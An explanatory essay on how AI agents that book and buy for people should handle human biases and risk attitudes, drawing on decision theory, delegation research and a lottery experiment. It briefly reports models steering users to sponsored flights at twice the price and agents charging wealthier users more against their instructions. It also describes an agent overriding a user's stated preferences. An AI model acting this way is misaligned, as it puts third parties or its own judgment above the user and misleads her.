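# Should AI agents that act for people decide as people do? Human biases, rational choices and user acceptance

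## What it means for an agent to decide as a person would, or rationally

A delegated agent is an AI system with authority to choose or act for a particular person, rather than only advise them. Economists and lawyers call that person the agent's principal. For example, Booking.com's agent, Lola, can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (CBS News, November 2026) reports that many consumers also use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots for tasks from product research to purchases, and that United refuses flight bookings made by agents, citing security and federal rules.

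People depart from the standard rules of rational choice in ways that psychologists and economists can often predict, and an agent that chooses for them needs some way to handle those departures. Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book a Friday morning flight to a friend's town and keep the price down. She has always taken nonstops, and a nonstop costs $420. A connecting flight costs $260 and lands at about the same time, provided she can change planes in 50 minutes. The agent books the connecting flight, and she is surprised when she sees the confirmation.

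A mirroring agent would choose what the principal would have chosen, including any bias, so it would have bought the nonstop. Correcting means keeping the principal's goals but removing what the agent judges to be an error in pursuing them. Suppose the traveller missed a connection last year and now acts as if the chance of missing one were one in three, while the recorded rate on this route is 4%. For her, the expense and trouble of a missed connection are equivalent to losing about $500. At one in three, the expected loss is $167, slightly more than the $160 she would save by connecting, so the nonstop looks right to her. At 4%, the expected loss is $20 and the connection is better by $140, so a correcting agent buys the connection. Serving interests means choosing what the agent judges best for the principal, even against her stated or shown preferences. Such an agent might notice that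 she would have to get up at four and faces a long drive after landing, and put her on a Thursday evening flight she never asked for.

All of these policies have defenders, or at least people who want to try them. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) proposed research on AI systems that "model, understand and possibly replicate" human cognitive biases. They wondered, for instance, whether people would trust a system more if it shared their preference for leaving things as they are and recommended fewer changes. They also raised the opposite use, an AI that counterbalances a person's aversion to risk. An older model for serving a person's interests is the fiduciary, someone with a legal or professional duty to act for another's benefit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding conversational agents to that standard. The agent would act in the user's best interests,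 disclose conflicts of interest and sometimes decline a request.

The policies lead to different choices because the things people want from an agent can conflict. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, took three requirements from earlier work on AI assistants (the user benefits, has control, and can predict what the assistant does) and argued that meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others. In their example, a cautious client who is saving for retirement and has full control over each investment would probably pick safe ones every time and end up with much less money. In the booking, mirroring gives the traveller the ticket she expects but costs her $140 on average. Correcting saves that money if the agent is right about the 4% and right that money and time are all she cares about.

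### Expected utility and its rules

"Rational" has several meanings in AI research. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, found no unified definition of a rational agent. A rational decision might be the one closest to what a human would make, the one with the best outcome, or a good one reached fast. In the narrower sense from decision theory, which is useful here, a choice is rational when it satisfies stated consistency rules, usually those of expected utility.

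A utility is a number for how much someone wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The utilities come from the person's own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but once they are fixed, her choices determine the other utilities.

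John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences among lotteries fit some set of utilities in this way if and only if they obey four rules:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
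- Independence: if she prefers one option to another, she still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing. Whatever two gambles have in common should drop out of the comparison.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. A traveller with intransitive preferences might swap a morning flight for a noon one, swap the noon one for an evening one, and then pay $20 to swap the evening flight for the morning one. She would then hold her original ticket and have lost $20. A person might notice this after one cycle, but an agent that faithfully followed her preferences and had a stored credit card might repeat the cycle many times.

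These rules test whether a choice suits a person's wants and beliefs, not whether those wants are sensible or those beliefs reasonable. Someone who likes long layovers and books the longest one available is rational by this standard. The traveller who habitually books nonstop flights is also rational, because she believes that one connection in three goes wrong, and given that belief the nonstop maximises her expected utility. She is wrong about how often connections are missed. An agent that corrects people's choices may therefore be correcting either a false belief or an inconsistency among preferences. Correcting a false belief is much easier to defend to the person, since the agent can show her the record.

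Expected utility is the prevailing account, though not the only one, of instrumental rationality, which is the choice of means to given ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Risk aversion matters most for delegation, and its standard illustration is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

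### The Allais choices

The first choice is between A, which gives $1 million for certain, and B, which gives $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second is between C, which gives $1 million with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing, and D, which gives $5 million with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Slovic and Tversky found this pattern in 17 of 29 subjects (59%) in a 1974 experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). When people can choose A, a 1% chance of winning nothing seems too big a risk to take for a chance at $5 million. In the second choice, they will probably win nothing either way, so one more percentage point of risk seems to matter little.

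Neither preference is a problem alone. Together they fit no assignment of utilities. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

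0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The second result reverses the inequality in the first. Since the utility scale is arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Preferring A then requires u(5) to be below 1.1, and preferring D requires it to be above 1.1.

A raffle with 100 tickets makes the broken rule visible.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
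| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so by Independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, A is identical to C and B to D. Someone who picks A and D has therefore let the shared column affect her choice.

An agent that obeys expected utility must therefore overrule this person at least once if it makes both choices for her. If it sets u(5) below 1.1, it takes A and then C. If it sets u(5) above 1.1, it takes B and then D. At exactly 1.1 it could match both her choices, but only by treating them as ties, when she has a firm preference in each. The theory does not determine which of her two choices the agent should override. An agent that had seen her choose only between A and B could infer a low value for u(5) and buy C for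 her, although she would have chosen D.

The derivation assumes that "nothing" is the same outcome everywhere. If drawing ticket 1 feels worse after turning down a sure million than it does in the second raffle, the two outcomes should have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. But an agent that describes outcomes this finely has to know how its principal would feel about prizes she passed up, and if it may redescribe outcomes at will, almost any behaviour will count as consistent. The dispute over whether Allais choices are errors at all belongs with the question of risk attitudes.

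### Why an agent's choice can look odd

The traveller expected a nonstop flight, but the agent chose a connection. The agent may have had better information, for example that the nonstop has left two hours late on most recent Fridays. It may have removed a bias, as in the calculation with the 4%. It may have misread her goal, if by "keep the price down" she meant only that she didn't want business class. Or it may have made a mistake, such as overlooking that changing planes also means changing terminals. A language model can also bring its own biases to the purchase.

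An agent's odd choice sometimes serves somebody other than the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that when Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading language models to favour sponsored products, most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price. This follow-up study also tested requests that an ordinary user could add. The best of these cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Such a request is easy to add, but it only helps a user who already suspects the problem.

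The principal receives the same email in all of these cases, and she can learn little from the outcome of the trip. If the true chance of a missed connection is 4%, she arrives on time 96 times in 100. If the agent has made a mistake and the true chance is 40%, the connection was a bad buy, but she still arrives on time 60 times in 100. An on-time arrival is therefore only 1.6 times as likely under the good judgement as under the bad one. An explanation from the agent may not help much either, because "this was the best value" fits nearly every case. To check the decision properly, she would have to do the work she delegated and gather the fares and delay records herself.

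A single user cannot detect some of the faults in an agent that acts for her. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for a pattern in which an agent recommends more expensive options, on average, to users whose personal data imply wealth, even when they have told it not to do this. The definition requires only a measured relation between the system's inputs and outputs, not bad intent. A wealthy user sees her own recommendation but cannot see what the agent would have recommended to a poorer user with the same request.

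Economists call the general difficulty the principal–agent problem. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets with AI delegates, defines the agency cost as the gap that opens when the delegate's objective departs from the principal's welfare. Agency theory holds that shared goals matter most where the principal cannot fully monitor the agent, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies this point to AI advisers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) works out how closely the two must agree for a principal to be willing to hand over any decision. She must defer completely to the agent's expectations if they have the same values, and if their values differ, the match must be nearly perfect. The model assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which real people and language models don't, so the result is best read as a sign of how demanding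 unlimited delegation is. Handing over only one kind of decision can be sensible on much weaker grounds.

### Acceptance, trust and stated approval

Acceptance is behaviour in which the principal lets the agent's choice stand or chooses to use the agent again. Trust is the belief that the agent is competent and on one's side. Stated approval is what someone tells a researcher about an agent or a choice, often a hypothetical one. The traveller might keep her connecting ticket because cancelling costs $200, even though she thinks the agent is incompetent. She might also trust the agent but rebook because she wants to read for three hours without interruption.

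Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on human decisions with AI advice and made the same distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which an observer can record. People who don't trust a system much may still rely on it because they have to. The students who thought aloud and gave interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics but used the AI anyway. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." An agent could therefore have high usage even if its users think poorly of it.

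Stated approval has a different weakness, since respondents give up nothing by expressing it. It can still show what people think they want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, and many wanted the AI to do a large part of the task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. But someone who answers that way may not read the confirmation before clicking "approve".

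Acceptance can also be misplaced. Raees and Papangelis separate over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. After screening 729 search results, they kept only 22 papers with objective measures of either. Those measures require a correct answer, and a booking doesn't come with one. The traveller who keeps the connection has accepted a wrong choice if the standard is what she would have picked herself, but a right one if the standard is her own goals and the 4% record. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether the agent's job was to mirror her or to correct her before counting her as over-reliant.

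## Risk: should an agent copy a person's attitude or apply a fixed one?

The traveller can learn from flight records that she overestimates her chance of missing a connection, but she can't learn from any record that she dislikes risk too much. Two people can agree on every probability, want the same things equally strongly and still choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ. An agent that acts for them therefore needs some attitude to risk as well as their goals and the facts.

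Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is fashionable and takes no reservations, and each has about a 50% chance of getting in. Restaurant B is mediocre but will hold a table. Both value dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B. Nate tries A, and Kate books B.

Suppose B is worth 1 to each of them, A is worth 2.2 and going without dinner is worth 0. The expected utility of trying A is 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1, which is more than the certain 1 from B. By that standard, Nate chooses well and Kate makes a small mistake.

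Most people are more like Kate. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery and noted where they switched to the riskier one. Depending on the condition, 56–81% were averse to risk, 13–29% were neutral and 6–15% sought it. An agent that maximised expected winnings would often choose differently from the person it acts for.

### A formula for Kate's caution

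The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory on which Kate's choice can be the best one for her. Risk-weighted expected utility ranks the outcomes from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. Kate is certain to get at least the worst outcome. Each step up from there adds the size of the improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

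Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or something better, and r is the person's risk function, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chance of a better outcome gets less weight than its probability, and the person is risk averse. If r(p) = √p, it gets more weight, and the person is risk seeking.

For Kate, take r(p) = p². Trying A guarantees her nothing and gives her a 0.5 chance of gaining 2.2, so it is worth 0 + 0.5² × 2.2 = 0.55. The table at B is worth 1, so she clearly prefers it. The square can be read as valuing a gamble as if Kate had to play it twice and keep the worse result. Two attempts to get into A would both succeed a quarter of the time, and a quarter of 2.2 is 0.55.

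She would prefer B even if she were much less cautious. If r(p) is p raised to some power, she prefers B whenever that power is above about 1.14. An agent that gets her attitude slightly wrong may therefore book the wrong restaurant.

### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two designs for agents that face such choices. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, so Kate's proxy books B and Nate's tries A. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that the developer sets, or at least keeps within bounds, and users choose among tools by their past performance. Such a tool may correct a user's attitude, or it may just be a product with a known attitude of its own, like a cautious investment fund.

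The case for proxies starts with a comparison to lawyers and personal assistants, who speak and act in a client's name. Third parties treat their actions as the client's own. An AI assistant that arranges meetings in Kate's name misrepresents her if it takes risks she never would, and she may find it hard to accept responsibility for its actions.

A proxy makes more sense if people care about risk for its own sake. Imagine a financial adviser who secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. The adviser has still harmed her if she minds having her savings gambled, but not if her caution was only a way to get money. I suspect many people would mind the gamble itself when it involves their pension but care only about the result when it involves a dinner reservation, in which case the right design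 would depend on the task.

AI tools can be compared to travel agents and doctors, who work for a client without standing in for her and aren't expected to share her fears. A doctor need not order every test that an anxious patient wants. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into crypto, but has no duty to help him do it. Developers also shouldn't copy some users' attitudes, such as that of a driver who likes to cut across lanes at 30 mph over the limit.

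A tool is easier to judge in advance because many people use the same one, whereas a proxy calibrated to one person has no track record when she starts to use it. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to a table of model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In a hypothetical calculation for 1970–2014, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to $892,028 in the aggressive portfolio, with a worst loss of 44.4%. An ordinary investor can compare those figures and choose a portfolio.

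Developers can also combine the two approaches. An agent might copy its user except where her attitude is reckless, or start from a default that she can shift a little. It might be more careful with large sums than with choosing restaurants. The 2024 proposal leans towards tools, partly on moral grounds and partly out of doubt that anyone can measure a user's attitude well enough to build a good proxy.

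### What developers owe the user

Developers who choose an agent's attitude to risk for its users take on duties. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare them to manufacturers, who must take reasonable care to avoid harm they can foresee. By that standard, a developer is negligent if it never tests how an agent handles risk, and reckless if it releases one that it knows takes unreasonable risks. Under the researchers' proposal, developers offering a set of travel assistants would publish how many flights each assistant's users miss and how long they wait in airports. Users could then share responsibility for the risks they choose.

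Asking the user to approve each decision doesn't fulfill the duty by itself. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in the United States. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, yet prosecutors charged only the test driver. An agent that asks for approval at the last moment, without giving the user the details or the time to consider them, similarly shifts the blame to her without giving her any control.

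It is harder to decide for a user whose attitude to risk is unknown. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. He needs everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to go without the repair.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this argument for a cautious default counts the harm of a loss but overlooks the harm of a missed gain. A client whose adviser was too timid can reasonably complain that she lost a chance at money she wanted. Treating losses as worse than missed gains of the same size is already risk averse, so the argument assumes part of its conclusion. It is most convincing where the loss is an injury, as with the seatbelts, and much less so for an investment that might have earned more.

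### Why hypothetical lotteries are a poor guide

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against the obvious way to build Kate's proxy, which is to ask her to choose between imaginary lotteries and fit a risk function to her answers. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real payoffs than with imaginary ones, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. People seem to underestimate how much they will avoid risk when the stakes are real, so a proxy built on imaginary choices would tend to take too much risk, especially with large sums.

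The answers also depend on how the researcher asks. People are much more risk averse when selling lotteries than when buying them. The ranking of people changes too, and someone who looks more cautious than her neighbour in one task can look less cautious in another, so a developer can't correct for the method by subtracting a fixed amount of caution. Attitudes to risk also vary with the subject. For example, a person may leave little time to catch a flight and still keep her pension in bonds.

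Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks in general works better. The economist Thomas Dohmen and his colleagues did this in a German survey of about 22,000 people, and the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. Self-reported risk attitudes in different areas, such as driving, health and finance, correlated at about 0.5, and one underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation.

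The 2024 proposal would therefore sort users into five classes by their answer on a scale from 0 to 10. For an international flight, an agent would get someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. It could then adjust to what the user does, but only within one area, so that what it learns from her flights doesn't affect her medical decisions. This is a sensible start, but an agent that knows only that Kate is in the class from 4 to 6 can't tell whether she is just above or just below the point at which she prefers B. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) uses an experiment on delegated lottery choices to test whether written instructions do better than past choices.

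### The attitudes that models already have

An agent that nobody has calibrated still has some attitude to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average and the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on their scale.

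Five of the nine models chose more cautiously for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 whoever would benefit. If tokens stand for utility, Kimi's switching point for a person corresponds to a power of about 1.37 in Buchak's formula. Kimi would then book Kate a table at B, while GPT-5.6 Sol would send her to try A.

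Newer models were mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones. Older models could usually work out the expected value, but details of the situation swayed them more often. The newer ones tended to compute the expected value and act on it, often without considering that a second unit of a good might be worth less than the first. Opus 5 was an exception. In one scenario, it managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a safe return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. It noted that the gamble had the higher expected return but refused it because a shortfall would hurt people with little time to recover.

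Two models were also more risk-averse at higher stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for a gamble worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a certain payment about 8% lower. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount grew from 10% to 24%. Someone who tries out an agent with a small account may therefore find it more cautious when she hands over her savings. These lotteries were also hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

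### Is caution an error?

A developer who gives Kate a risk-neutral agent might say that it helps her, because she wants good dinners and her caution lowers her utility by 0.1 each time. That depends on whether her attitude to risk is a mistake.

Buchak argues that avoiding risk can be rational. A person's beliefs determine how likely she thinks each outcome is, and her desires determine how much she values it, but she still has to decide how to pursue what she wants when she can't be sure of getting it. She may reasonably prefer a guarantee of something decent to a chance of something excellent. Kate, for example, will have only one dinner tonight, not the average of the possible dinners. Someone who follows Buchak's formula also has transitive preferences, so the money pump from the previous section doesn't work on her, and she never picks an option that is worse however things turn out.

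She does break Independence, which lets the theory allow for the usual Allais choices. With r(p) = p², both choices fit if she values $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. Defenders of expected utility reply that rationality requires Independence and that breaking it has practical disadvantages.

An agent that applies a person's risk aversion to each choice separately can refuse a series of bets that the person would accept as a package. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. One toss gains $125 on average, while a hundred gain $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. If we treat dollars as utility, a person who gives a probability p of doing better a weight of p² values a single toss at −$312.50 and the package of a hundred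 at about $7,600.

An agent that copied her refusal toss by toss would turn down all hundred, although by her own attitude to risk she should want the package. Correcting the refusal therefore helps her by her own standards, and an agent that makes many small decisions will often face this situation. The argument requires the gambles to be largely independent, though, because a hundred shares that all fall in the same crash are closer to one large toss.

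Another problem arises when a decision has stages. Suppose a friend has an 80% chance of getting Kate a table at A. If he fails, she can take B or try A's door, with the usual 50% chance. If she plans to try the door, her total chance of eating at A is 90%, and the plan is worth 0.9² × 2.2 = 1.782. If she plans to fall back on B, she is sure of at least 1 and has an 80% chance of 1.2 more, so the plan is worth 1 + 0.8² × 1.2 = 1.768. She therefore plans to try the door. But if the friend fails, she is back at her original choice, where the door is worth 0.55 and B is worth 1, so she now prefers B.

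An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because the friend's 80% is common to both plans and so doesn't affect which one it prefers. Kate could stick to her plan against her later wishes, or foresee her change of mind and settle for the plan she ranks lower. Her agent would need to know which. An instruction to copy Kate's attitude to risk is incomplete unless it specifies whether the attitude applies to the whole evening or to each step.

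These arguments give an agent a fairly strong reason to correct a person's caution in small, frequent choices, but much less reason to overrule them on a single large one, such as whether to have risky surgery, because good and bad outcomes can't average out over many choices.

One can also defend Kate's choice within expected utility theory by deriving her utilities from her own choices. If she prefers B to an even chance of A, then A is worth less than 2 to her, and booking B maximises her expected utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep utility and risk attitude separate, so that they can distinguish Kate, who loves A but hates gambling on it, from someone who dislikes the food. But the developer who says she is making an error needs that separation too, because he has to know from something other than her gambles that A is worth 2.2 to her.

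### Purifying preferences

Welfare economists face a more general version of this problem. If people's choices contain errors, satisfying the preferences those choices reveal may not make people better off. A common response is to work out which preferences a person would have without the errors and satisfy those instead. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden named this "preference purification" in a 2016 paper and argued that it relies on an unsupported view of the mind.

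In that picture, each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell of limited attention, weak self-control and faulty reasoning that distorts what the agent wants. Removing the distortions would reveal the agent's preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected that psychology gives no reason to expect such an agent to exist. For example, someone might take cake when a cafeteria displays cake first, and fruit when it displays fruit first. Even with perfect attention, reasoning and self-control, he may still feel more like having whatever he sees first. This involves no mistake in reasoning, and he may have no settled preference to recover.

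A correcting agent can therefore find an inconsistency without finding what the person really wants. It may notice that Kate plans to try the door and then changes her mind, but it cannot tell from this alone whether the plan or the change of mind is the distortion. If it removes her caution because expected utility theory doesn't include any, it is attributing the theory's standard to her.

The criticism of purification is weaker when the correction concerns a factual mistake. The traveller's belief that one connection in three goes wrong is false whatever her inner life is like, and she would presumably want to know. Misreading a price is the same kind of mistake. The criticism is stronger when the supposed error is a pattern of preference, such as an attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues face a related difficulty with what they call deep preferences, the ones that would best fit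 a person's values and commitments. They consider these perhaps the ideal target but also the hardest to elicit, and set them aside.

### What people do when they see the conflict

One way to find out whether a person regards an inconsistency as an error is to show it to her. In a 1974 experiment on the Allais choices, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against Independence and let them choose again. Violations persisted even after people had read a clear statement of the rule, which is evidence against the view that people break Independence only because they haven't noticed it.

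*When Choices Are Mistakes*, a 2022 laboratory study by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, found more support for the rules. Subjects first said which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer, and then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule that someone had selected, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let the person reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the standard rules, and many changed their lottery choices to fit them.

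The results can be reconciled because the rules came from different sources. Slovic and Tversky told people about a rule that an expert thought they should obey, while Nielsen and Rehbeck held people to rules they had picked themselves, so a violation was a failure by their own standard. Neither experiment shows that an agent may correct people's choices without telling them. In both, some people who understood the conflict kept the choice that violates the theory, and an agent that had changed it for them would have been wrong about what they wanted.

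An agent could use the later procedure. It might tell Kate that she planned to try the door if her friend failed but now seems to want B, and ask which she would rather keep. Asking this once about a pension would be reasonable, though it would be tiresome for every dinner. Her answer would be better evidence than another round of imaginary lotteries.

### What developers ask of their models

The largest developers have written rules that bear on these choices. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when their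 instructions don't cover a situation.

Instructions still come first in most cases. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, written before the October revision, explains the reason for this chain of command. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is an argument against agents that serve a user's interests over the user's objections, whether or not the agent's judgment is good.

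According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised text also has a new part on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what someone intends and prefers. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. A model could use Kate's past bookings as evidence that she likes a guaranteed table, which is close to acting as a proxy, while the boundaries OpenAI sets resemble the limits on a tool.

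It is uncertain how much this changes in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

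Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to the user's deeper goals and unstated standards. It should respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If Claude disagrees with how she wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should do it her way. It should also give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If she asks for help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally favour her autonomy.

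Under either document, if Kate tells the agent to book B, it should do so, and it may mention that she has an even chance at A. If she asks only for a good dinner, both documents leave the agent to judge how much risk she would want it to take.

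## Lottery choices: how well an agent copies a person from examples or instructions

To judge how much risk its user would take, an agent can use what she has told it or what she has chosen before. An instruction like the traveller's "keep the price down" leaves a lot unsaid, and a few past bookings fit many attitudes to risk. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, compares the two kinds of information using lotteries with real payments, which avoids the main doubt about hypothetical ones.

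### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

The 267 subjects, all US adults, each saw 13 pairs of lotteries and chose one lottery from each pair. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Later they made their own choices from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the experimenters would use those choices to grade the agents.

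Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each subject, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The examples agent received her first 13 choices, and the prompt agent received her instructions. Each subject earned $5 plus the outcome of one lottery from the new pairs. A random draw decided whether that lottery was her own choice or an agent's, so a careless prompt could cost her money.

The match rate is the share of the 13 new choices on which agent and subject agreed.

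| Basis for predicting the new choices | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the subject | 65% |
| Claude with two of her choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| Claude with her own prompt | 71% |
| Claude with an AI-written prompt based on her 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with her 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected-utility model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The examples agent matched about three percentage points more choices than the prompt agent, or one extra match in roughly 30 choices. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Most of the agents' success also didn't depend on information about the individual, since Claude matched 65% of a subject's choices without any. In two of the 13 pairs, one lottery was plainly better than the other, and the examples agent matched 99% of those choices. On the other 11 pairs, it matched about 70% and the prompt agent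 about 66%.

Giving the agent two of the subject's choices from the hard pairs, or two from pairs designed to reveal Allais-type patterns, worked as well as giving it the subject's prompt. Two choices from the easy pairs did not work as well, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. An agent may therefore learn as much from asking its user two well-chosen questions as from a paragraph of instructions.

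The expected-utility model in the last row uses no language model. It describes a subject's attitude to risk by a number ρ in the utility function u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), and allows for some random error in her choices. At ρ = 0 she is risk-neutral. At ρ = 0.5 her utility rises with the square root of the money, so she values $10 for certain the same as an even chance of $40 or nothing. With ρ estimated from her first 13 choices, the model predicted her new choices about as well as the examples agent did, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. For simple lotteries, a language model has no clear advantage over this formula in predicting choices, although it can also follow written instructions and carry out tasks.

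### Why people's own words do worse

The agent can learn nearly as much from a good enough prompt as from the choices themselves. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each subject, giving it the subject's 13 choices and the same writing instructions the subject had received. These prompts raised the match rate to 73%. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Subjects used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as subjects did.

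Suppose a subject writes that she takes the safe lottery unless the other pays a lot more. The agent has to guess how much "a lot" is. If it is instead shown that she chose $10 over an even chance of $25, but chose an even chance of $45 over $10, it can estimate that the prize she needs to take the gamble is between $25 and $45.

AI-written prompts aren't always better than the ones people write themselves. When GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, both wrote the prompts and made the choices, the match rate was 71%, no better than with the subjects' own. With Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74%. A developer could have an agent draft a description of the user from a few of her choices and let her correct it before the agent spends her money. The experiment didn't test whether people would recognise themselves in such a description.

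The results also varied widely between people. The examples agent did better for 46% of subjects and the prompt agent for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was smaller for people who were more comfortable with AI and for more patient people, who may have written better prompts.

### People with Allais-type patterns

Consider a choice between a small prize for certain and an 80% chance of a large one. Now divide both chances by four, so that the choice is between a 25% chance of the small prize and a 20% chance of the large one. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, expected utility theory requires the same preference both times, because

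u(small) > 0.8 u(large) if and only if 0.25 u(small) > 0.2 u(large).

Yet many people take the certain prize in the first choice and the small chance of the large prize in the second. Six of each subject's first 13 pairs tested for this pattern, for the Allais pattern itself, and for the reverse of each. A subject could show up to four such effects. A quarter of subjects showed none, and 23% showed three or four.

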